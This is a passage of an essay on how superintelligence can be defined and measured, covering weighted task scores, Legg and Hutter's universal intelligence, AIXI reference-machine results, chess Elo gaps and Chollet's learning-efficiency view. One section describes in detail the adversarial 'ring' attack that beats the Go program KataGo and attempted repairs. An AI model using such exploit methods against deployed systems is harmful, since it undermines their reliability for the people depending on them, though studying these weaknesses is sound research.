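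The plain average puts B well ahead of A, but it gives the tasks equal weight. Let the fourth task have weight w and the other three share the rest equally. A averages 12 on those three and B averages 20, so A's overall score is 12(1 − w) + 11w, or 12 − w, and B's is 20(1 − w) + 8w, or 20 − 12w. B is ahead of A if w is below 8/11, or about 73%, and falls behind the best humans if w is above about 83%. Someone who thinks intelligence is mostly understanding other people could therefore rank A first, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that nothing in the nature of intelligence proves this person wrong.

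However, A scores higher than the best humans under any choice of weights, because it is better at all four tasks. Its score would differ between Model X and Model Y, but it would rank above us under both, and under any other formula that rewards better performance at each task. The main reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is that the arbitrary choice of weights affects which side ranks higher only when each side is better at something.

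They would probably answer that such a machine is unlikely, because they expect AI's abilities to stay uneven for as long as it is built differently from us. Kelly expects the same, arguing that engineering involves trade-offs and that a general-purpose device can't outperform specialised ones. The trade-off is real, but to dominate us a general machine would have to beat people at every task, not specialised machines. A phone is a worse camera than a professional one, and its calculator has fewer functions than mathematical software, but its pictures are sharper than anyone can draw and it does sums faster than anyone can. Both views are also forecasts about what engineers will build. If they are right, superintelligence won't arrive, but the word will still have a meaning.

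Ranking minds within each task can also be hard. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can explore unfamiliar game-like worlds and work out the goal for themselves. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on this test under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. One could argue for using either score. Some tasks don't have an agreed ranking even for people. Nobody can put the great novelists in order, since one is better at plot and another at dialogue. Dividing "writing novels" into smaller tasks would make each comparison easier, but it would also change the number of tasks.

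### Counting domains

The number of tasks matters because Bostrom wrote "virtually all", which allows exceptions. He was surely right to allow them, since otherwise one odd failure would disqualify a machine that outdid us at everything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about image-recognition systems, which can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They note that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes for that reason that people lack general intelligence.

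But "virtually all" requires some way of counting tasks, and the result depends on how we divide them, even when the system stays the same. System B is superhuman at three tasks out of four, or 75%, which isn't virtually all. We could divide each of its three strong tasks (proving theorems, programming and drug design) into ten, so that proving theorems becomes algebra, geometry, number theory and so on. If B is superhuman at each part, it is now superhuman at 30 tasks out of 31, or 97%. We could instead divide only reading people's feelings into ten, such as spotting embarrassment, telling grief from tiredness, and knowing when a joke has gone too far. If B is worse than us at all ten, it is superhuman at only 3 tasks out of 13, or 23%.

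Real tests involve the same choice. According to the AGI Society, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general intelligence. This is a sensible test, but what a score of eight shows depends on which ten tasks they picked. Other researchers could merge two of the tasks and add one that no machine can yet do, which could lower the same system's score.

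One could avoid counting by asking how much each exception matters. A machine that was worse than us only at limericks would count as a superintelligence for nearly every purpose, while one that couldn't remember anything for more than an hour might not, though each has a single weakness. This seems better than counting, but judging how much an exception matters amounts to giving it a weight. Bostrom's definition therefore avoids weights only if it is read as allowing no exceptions, and his wording is looser than that.

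### Every possible environment

We might avoid these choices by including every possible task. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter tried to define a single scale this way in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They observed that the result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which problems the testers include and how they weight them, which in turn depends on the testers' culture and theory of intelligence. After comparing psychologists' definitions, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they expressed this definition mathematically.

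In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game with two coins, in which the agent guesses how many will land heads and receives a reward if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The rewards define the goal, so almost any game, puzzle or job can be put in this form. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

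Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
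- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

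Some weighting is unavoidable, because E contains infinitely many environments and giving them all the same positive weight would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. In an IQ test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then gives 58, but we think it's intelligent to ignore it.

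By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess is only one environment and takes many bits to describe. A crude program that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed would score higher, because it can do a little better than chance in a huge number of simple environments. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, which no real computer could do. Legg and Hutter were less sure where to put people, since much of the brain is specialised for handling our particular senses, and they wondered whether we would score much higher than some learning programs. If we didn't, most people would conclude that Υ measures something other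 than intelligence, rather than that those programs were nearly as smart as us.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects simplicity (Occam's razor) as the reason for weighting them. Even for those who accept simplicity, measuring it is a problem because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Legg and Hutter knew this but considered it minor, because a program can be translated from one machine to another by adding a fixed number of bits, so complexity changes by at most that number.

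In their formula, though, complexity is an exponent, so if translation adds 20 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of about a million. A system that only makes predictions can recover from bad starting weights because it keeps seeing how its predictions turn out, but an agent may never try the action that would show that its assumptions are wrong.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI, a supposedly perfect agent, can behave with an unfortunate choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter pick any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and then a reference machine that gives a very large weight to a particular environment. This environment behaves like an ordinary one as long as the agent does nothing, but pays zero reward for ever if the agent does anything else. An AIXI that uses this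 machine will keep doing nothing unless its prospects are already terrible, so it never discovers that the punishment doesn't exist. Measured with a different reference machine, it can score as close as you like to the lowest possible intelligence.

They also kept AIXI fixed and changed the measure so that AIXI would score badly. Whatever AIXI's first action is, one can choose weights that favour a world in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while an agent that starts with a different action can score almost 1. For any rule that a computer could follow, even the rule of doing nothing, some reference machine gives it an intelligence score very close to the maximum.

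These reference machines seem absurd, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. However, nobody has managed to define a natural one. Markus Müller had earlier tried to single out machines that other machines can easily imitate, but the mathematical problem has no solution. We could insist on machines whose programs are easy to translate into those of some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model Y therefore appears even in a measure designed to be free of cultural bias.

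### When nothing dominates anything

Dominance doesn't need weights, but it also fails as a way to compare agents if we consider every environment. An agent is "Pareto optimal" if no other agent dominates it. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but years later Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

Their proof starts by supposing that a clever agent dominates a stupid one. The two must behave differently somewhere, so there is a point at which they have had the same experiences and then choose different actions. One can then construct an environment that reproduces those experiences and, from then on, always gives full reward to an agent that acts as the stupid one does and nothing to any other. A computer could easily simulate this environment, so it belongs on the list. The clever agent does worse there, so it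 doesn't dominate the stupid one. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because every agent has some that favour it.

Legg and Hutter had already described a game like this. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, you get the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but saying yes to that one gets you shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. They used the story to explain why a measure of intelligence shouldn't depend on success in any one situation. It also shows why a more intelligent player can't be guaranteed to do at least as well as a less intelligent one in every situation.

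If "all domains" meant all possible environments, a superintelligence would not dominate people, and people would not dominate goldfish. Doing well across all possible environments is also not good evidence that a system would do well on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads, although it is Pareto optimal and would beat Google's driving software in environments unrelated to driving.

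Bostrom's definition therefore needs the words "of interest". They exclude buddy environments, which reward arbitrary behaviour and don't correspond to any task people want done. The remaining tasks include proving theorems, treating illness, winning lawsuits, running companies and persuading voters. A person dominates a goldfish across these tasks, and a machine might dominate a person.

Whoever writes the list will base it on human interests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this anthropocentric, and as a ranking of minds in general it is. But people who worry about superintelligence mostly want to know whether a machine could outdo us in the activities that decide what happens to us. A list of human concerns is right for that purpose, since being bad at echolocation, for example, would not make a machine less worrying.

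A more practical danger is that people will revise the list of domains once they know the results. Enthusiasts can dismiss whatever a machine does badly as uninteresting, and sceptics can always think of another task. They can avoid this by agreeing on the list beforehand. The list can also depend on the question. According to MIRI, Bostrom expected a self-improving machine to put electrical engineering ahead of impressionist painting. A list for judging danger could therefore leave painting out, but a list for judging whether artists will keep their jobs would have to include it.

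### How much is "greatly"?

Dominance is enough to show that a machine exceeds us, but Bostrom wrote "greatly exceeds". A machine that was one per cent better than us at everything would dominate us, but it would not be the kind of machine people fear. To call a machine greatly better, we need to know something about the size of the gap, and what we can say about that depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions between types of scale in 1946.

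An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention. The gap between 10 °C and 20 °C is the same size as the gap between 20 °C and 30 °C, but 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for weight, duration, and temperature in kelvins.

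In the table above, system A dominates the best humans even if all the scores are ordinal. To compare averages, we also have to decide how many points on one task are worth a point on another. Suppose we multiply every score on the fourth task, reading feelings, by ten. The best humans then get 100 on that task, A gets 110 and B gets 80. The totals become 146 for A and 140 for B, so A overtakes B even though nobody's performance has changed.

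Single scores for AI models are easy to misread. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index, on which GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162.5. The 8% difference depends on where Epoch set the scale. If it had added 850 to every score, the difference would have been about 1%, so the scores don't show that Fable 5 is 8% more capable. At best the index is an interval scale, meaning that only the differences between scores can be compared. GPT-5.4 Pro scores about 158.6, so if the statistics behind the index are sound, the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro was roughly twice as big as the step from there to Fable 5. The index doesn't show how far any of these models is from a human being.

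IQ is a worse scale for this because it only ranks people against each other. Test designers rank people's raw scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so an IQ of 130 means roughly that you did better than 98% of people. If the bell curve held all the way up, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and higher scores wouldn't correspond to any rank. That includes the 6,455 of Bostrom's imaginary machine, which is more than 420 standard deviations above average. Bostrom's own objection, in a passage MIRI quotes, was that the machine might only be good at IQ questions. He adds that researchers may develop measures that suit machines better, but that we still couldn't infer from a very high score what the machine could achieve in practice.

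"Greatly" is easier to define one domain at a time, because many domains have a natural unit. A programmer can finish a job in a tenth of the time, a doctor can make half as many wrong diagnoses, and a negotiator can win 99 cases in 100 against the best opponents. The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete is measured in hours, a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say that it doubles every few months. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in AI performance by any measure. There is now some evidence for software, though not for intelligence as such. We can therefore call a machine greatly superhuman if it has a large lead in each domain by that domain's own measure, without converting between units. The size of the lead required is still a matter of judgement.

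Vague words can still be useful. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that if writing catches on, "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. The merchant has no unit for knowledge, and so could not have said that society would know 40 times as much by a certain date. We would now say that several different things grew at different rates. But the prediction was good, and better than the common belief that knowledge only decays. The same could be true of a prediction that machines will become far more intelligent than us.

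### A score out of 100

Despite these difficulties, people want a number, and the best-known recent attempt to provide one is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Its more than thirty authors include both Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The paper defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests and which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones. The paper scores AI in ten equally weighted domains. The figures below show each model's score out of ten in each domain.

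| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain in this table, so no choice of weights could reverse their order. But the weights do affect the totals, and therefore any claim about how close GPT-5 was to the human level. Three of the ten domains concern memory, which was a weak area for both models. If we merged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5 would get about 65%.

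How the scores are combined matters even more. An average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information should count as generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the total with formulas that penalize weaknesses more heavily. GPT-5 scored 58% with the ordinary average, one point above the published total. It scored 16% with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, and 0% with the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages over a range of such formulas, gave 24%.

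Even the 16% depends on a technical choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 0.1%, the mean would have been about 31%. Fourati is right that some weaknesses make other strengths useless, as a good engine is no use in a car without wheels. But whether a lack of long-term memory is that serious depends on the job. A model that forgets everything overnight would make a poor family doctor, though it could still prove a theorem in an afternoon.

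Hendrycks and colleagues also chose which domains to include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and that they left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell, touch and bodily coordination. They left these out to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half of the total weight to sensory and motor ability. A disembodied system that was perfect at everything else could score 100% on the Hendrycks measure but would score only 50% on the LAPITHS one. The LAPITHS measure also marks each ability as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the marks, which treats an ordinal scale as an interval one.

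Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say other weights could be reasonable and the total could mislead, since a system might score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. Their domains also have the advantage of coming from a theory that psychologists developed for people, before anyone knew which domains would be hard for AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them for this, because nobody can quietly drop a domain after seeing a system fail at it. It adds that the theory's good record with people doesn't extend to later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight them.

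Commercial indexes change their contents more freely. The testing company Artificial Analysis currently builds its Intelligence Index from nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). It has moved more than a dozen others to a "legacy" list, including several that were standard measures of progress a year or two ago. Replacing tests is reasonable once the best models get nearly everything right, but each replacement slightly changes what the index measures.

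A score like that of Hendrycks and colleagues is also limited as a guide to superintelligence because it stops at 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, on questions that a well-educated adult might answer. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later could not have scored any higher on them.

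## Calculators, chess engines and what breadth adds

A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person. If a superintelligence is anything that beats people at a task that takes thought, then pocket calculators, which have been on sale since the 1970s, are superintelligences. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* raises this problem with defining superintelligence as simply exceeding human intelligence. The site adds that, by this standard, a dog is superintelligent at catching drug smugglers.

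Bostrom had seen this problem in his 2014 book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He says that bats already outperform humans at interpreting sonar, calculators at arithmetic and chess programs at chess, and that software will outperform us at more tasks. But he thinks further "profound issues" will arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

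This answer is about consequences and doesn't require a broad machine to be a different kind of thing from a calculator. Suppose a job has ten steps and machines can do nine of them. The employer still needs somebody for the tenth, and that person can notice a mistake, ask for more money or refuse to go on. The ability to do the tenth step may be no more impressive than the other nine abilities, but it changes the situation far more, because once a machine has it, the employer no longer needs anyone there.

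It is harder to say whether breadth also adds something to the machine itself. Game-playing programs are a good place to start because they have enormous ability but almost no breadth.

### How far ahead chess programs are

Chess players and chess programs have ratings on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

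E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Stockfish, the strongest chess program for ordinary processors, is free to download. CCRL, a group that runs matches between chess programs, rates it at about 3650. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882 (RamaChess, *What is Stockfish 18 Elo?*, 2026). A gap of 768 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 98.8%. In a hundred-game match, Carlsen at his peak could expect a little over one point, or roughly two draws and 98 defeats. A player 768 points below Carlsen would be rated 2114, the level of a strong club player.

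These numbers are rougher than they look. People are rated on games against other people, and the programs on CCRL's lists on games against other programs, so the two scales may not line up. A program's rating also depends on the list. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, reports another testing group's rating of 3612 for Stockfish 18. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same version at 4093 in a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, and at 3829 in another variant.

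Within one list, the formula can predict scores accurately. The weakest program on one of Banks's lists faced opponents rated 392 points higher on average, and it scored 9.3% against an expected 9.5%. But on a different list, a program whose opponents were rated 143 points higher scored 21.5% instead of the expected 30.5%, so even the difference in strength that a point represents can vary.

Thinking time is a better measure of the lead, because a second is the same length for both sides. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, would be an even match for the world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds to the champion's two hours. They have kept improving it since. According to the September 2026 announcement of version 19, it is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, and a 44-point lead gives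 an expected score of about 56%.

Machines greatly exceed us at chess by any reasonable reading of Bostrom's definition, and the consequences have been small. Carlsen still makes a living from the game, and people who worry about superintelligence don't worry about Stockfish. It still couldn't play draughts if its developers raised its rating by another thousand points.

### Losing to a bad player at Go

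Even within a single game, "superhuman" can be more complicated than a high rating. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and even without the search it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

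The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that Go programs use. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but one could call it a technicality. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

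They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, and then captures the whole ring. For most of such a game KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%, often until a single move before the capture. The attacker also worked against KataGo without the repair:

| KataGo's search per move (roughly, positions examined) | Games the attacker won |
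| --- | --- |
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 search visits per move. With ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move, even on an expensive home computer.

The attacker is a terrible Go player that loses even to human amateurs, so the results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat these amateurs, and the amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can describe this. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, while its losses to amateurs would put it far below.

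People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

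In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three fixes for the problem. KataGo's developers had already begun the first in December 2022, when they began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The updated program learned to beat the original attacker, but an attacker with further training won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a quite different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against an earlier version that searched less.

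For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, then a new attacker trained against the updated KataGo. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games against it at the higher search setting, after about a quarter as much training. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a newer design, in case the old one was at fault. The new program played at a professional level but lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

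The repairs meant that attacks took more computation, and KataGo could learn to resist any fixed attack with little extra training. But people can easily deal with the rings that beat it, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation.

Whether KataGo is superhuman at Go therefore depends on its opponent. It is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but against someone who has studied its weakness, it makes blunders that an amateur would avoid. Go involves many smaller tasks, and KataGo isn't better than a decent amateur at all of them, because the amateur handles large rings of stones better. This barely affects its average results, since such rings rarely matter unless an opponent sets out to make them. Average performance is a fair guide to a program that designs drugs, because the program has no opponent looking for its weak spots. It is a less reliable guide in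 war or computer security, where people do look for them.

People may have weaknesses like KataGo's that no one has found, because nobody can play millions of games against an unchanging copy of a Go professional. But a professional who lost two games to a ring attack would probably not lose a third that way. KataGo's network stays the same from one game to the next, and even after its developers trained it on ring positions, it had trouble with rings of a slightly different shape.

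### One more button

Critics of superintelligence can use the calculator to make a stronger argument than the joke about definitions. The argument begins with a calculator that can only add, which then gets buttons for subtraction, multiplication and square roots. Further buttons play chess as well as Stockfish does, read X-rays and draft contracts. Each button does something useful and leaves the others unchanged. Eventually there is a button for every intellectual job that anyone has ever paid for.

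The finished machine would outdo people in every domain of interest, so it would meet Bostrom's definition, but no step in building it produced a new kind of thing. If the calculator with four buttons had no plans and no will, it is hard to see how the ten-thousandth button could supply them. It would be very odd to say that this machine stands to us as we stand to chimpanzees, because it is still a calculator, only with more functions.

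This objection is stronger than the old puzzle about heaps, in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap. Everyone agrees that there is a heap in the end, whereas the critic says that adding buttons only ever gives you more buttons, or what Pinker called "just better and better gadgets".

### A box of ten thousand programs

Suppose engineers build this machine as a box containing ten thousand programs, each better than any person at one task, and a switch that picks one of them. The box would be extremely valuable, but there are things it couldn't do.

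The box couldn't handle a task that nobody had put on the list, and real tasks vary too much for even a list of ten thousand to cover them. Suppose a flood cuts off a hospital, and someone has to decide which patients to move first with three boats and a failing generator. The box might contain the best programs for weather forecasting, triage and timetables, and still have none for this. AI Myths points out that even a small change in the rules of a task, which a person would easily adapt to, can make a narrow program useless. The engineers can add a program for flooded hospitals, but only if they anticipate the need before a flood happens.

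Choosing which program to run also takes intelligence. If a person operates the switch, they have to recognise what sort of problem they have and which program suits it, and that is a good part of the thinking. An automatic switch would have to take any request, however worded, and work out which of ten thousand programs to run. That would require a very broad skill, and the switch might well be the most intelligent part of the box.

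So far the switch runs one program and stops. Suppose it can also pass the result of one program to another. Ten programs used one at a time give ten possibilities, but in chains of five, with repeats allowed, they give 10^5, or 100,000, sequences. An eleventh program adds one possibility if programs run one at a time, but it adds 11^5 − 10^5 = 61,051 sequences if they run in chains of five. The objection depends on each new program leaving the others as they were. This is false once programs can be combined, because a new one makes the old ones more useful.

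The number of possible chains does overstate the gain from combining programs. Some chains duplicate others, as adding 3 and then 4 gives the same answer as adding 4 and then 3. Most chains of unlike programs produce nonsense, because a program that reads X-rays can't take a chess move as input. The good chains are also hard to find. Ten thousand programs can form 10^20 chains of five, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Combining programs is only useful if something can choose well among the combinations, so a better switch may help more than another thousand programs.

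The history of computing also has a counterexample to the claim that nothing new ever appears. A simple calculator becomes a general-purpose computer once it has a memory for instructions and can choose its next instruction based on its last result. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. Most people would call that a new kind of machine, and it took only a few additions. But a computer does nothing without software, so people still had to write a program for each new task.

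A box of separate programs would count as one system under the approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), though one might object that it isn't one. This Google DeepMind paper proposes testing an AI system as a whole, including any built-in tools and modules, because its parts are often hard to separate and because the human brain has modules too. The paper acknowledges a drawback. A model will seem more intelligent whenever somebody builds better tools around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But the paper also lists learning among the ten mental faculties to measure, and the box would score nothing on that.

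### Having skills and learning them

The box's worst limitation is that it can't learn, since a machine that could learn might make up for the other limitations by itself. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, separates having skills from acquiring them. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what was built into the system, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems end up equally good at a game, the one that needed less practice and less help from its designers is more intelligent.

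Chollet pointed out that a system with unlimited experience or unlimited built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to deal with new ones. The box is such a system. It has real skills, but the engineers did the learning that produced them. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes a recording in which Chollet makes the same distinction, calling intelligence a process and skill its output.

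To test for the process, he created the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people and hard to solve from memory or by trying every possibility. They measure how much a machine needs to see, compared with a person, before it works out a puzzle, so training on large amounts of data should help less than it does on other tests. ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did so well, belongs to this series. If the puzzles measure what they are supposed to, the best AI systems can already do something the box can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that they measure only a talent for one class of abstract puzzle.

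*On a measure of intelligence* favors the definition but suggests that our everyday notion of intelligence may cover more than learning efficiently. Some people with brain damage can't form new memories. An engineer in that condition who could still solve hard design problems would learn very little, but we would still call her intelligent.

Learning efficiency may also matter less than Chollet's definition suggests if we care about what a machine can bring about. By the time of the first ring attack, KataGo had used more than 15,000 processor-days of training, or about 41 years on a single processor. A person can become good at Go with far fewer games than KataGo played. But a company can run thousands of processors at once, and KataGo still became better than any person at ordinary play. Efficient learning matters most when practice is scarce, as with a new disease or in the first days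 of a war.

A critic can accept all of this and reply that learning and combining are capabilities too. On this view, a machine that can learn is like a calculator with one very useful extra button, and "more capable" describes it well. This is hard to fault as a point about words, since engineers add no mysterious ingredient when they give a machine a way to learn.

The comparison with a calculator stops being reassuring once the machine can learn. A buyer can read the labels on the box's ten thousand programs and be sure that none of them forges signatures. For a machine that learns, the labels describe only what it can do today. Its makers would have to predict what it will be able to do after another month of practice, and they may discover a new ability only when the machine first uses it. Describing the machine as "just more capable" is accurate but doesn't help them make that prediction.

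The critic's better point is that people also learn and combine skills. The box can't make up for its inability to learn by running for longer or having more memory, so by the standard set out earlier it does differ in kind from a machine that learns. But it differs from people in the same way, so this difference gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would differ in kind from us.

### Drexler's pool of services

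The engineer K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, accepts that AI could become superintelligent but denies that it would have to be a single being. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems. Some AI systems solve mathematical problems and others design proteins. Companies can copy a model onto thousands of machines, connect a vision model to a language model, or let one model hand tasks to another. Drexler sees a great deal of intelligence in these systems but no distinct entity that has it.

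He also thinks people wrongly assume that learning and acting always go together in machines, as they do in humans. We use "intelligent" for both abilities, praising children for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. Engineers can separate the two in AI by training a model on data they have chosen, testing it, and then putting it to work in a form that no longer changes. "Self-improvement" also sounds less exotic on this view, because AI research is a collection of tasks that AI systems increasingly do, and no machine has to modify itself.

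Such a pool could do much more than the box of ten thousand programs, because when no existing service could handle a task, other services could collect data and train a new one. In time the pool might outperform people in virtually every domain without any part of it having plans for the world. Bostrom's definition requires an "intellect", and it's debatable whether a pool is one, though his idea of a collective superintelligence comes close. Either way, the pool could be as broad as a single superintelligent agent, so a critic is right that having ten thousand abilities doesn't give a system a will.

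It is less clear that people would keep their AI in this form. Somebody has to decide which services to run and in what order, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly as services are added. People could make these decisions for a drug trial that takes two years. But if services finished a step every second, waiting for people to decide would slow the project down, and its owners would be tempted to let another AI system choose. A system that spends weeks selecting steps towards a goal and directing other systems is hard to tell apart from an agent.

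Drexler grants that powerful agents are possible and would create security problems, but he thinks their value is "surprisingly small", because other ways of organising AI can achieve as much and are easier to manage. Companies now build AI systems that work through long software tasks with little supervision, so they evidently see some value in agents. This counts against expecting a pool to appear by default, though it doesn't refute his claim that such a pool could do the same work.

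### Performance and breadth as separate axes

Calculators, Stockfish and ChatGPT are easier to place on a grid than on a single scale. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks over which it performs that well. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the language models as they were in 2023.

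| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Online workers who do small tasks for a program |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
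| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most tasks, and it may be much better at some of them. ChatGPT, for example, was "Competent" at short essays in 2023 but only "Emerging" at mathematics, so it went in the "Emerging" row. The best systems have improved so much since then that this column is badly out of date.

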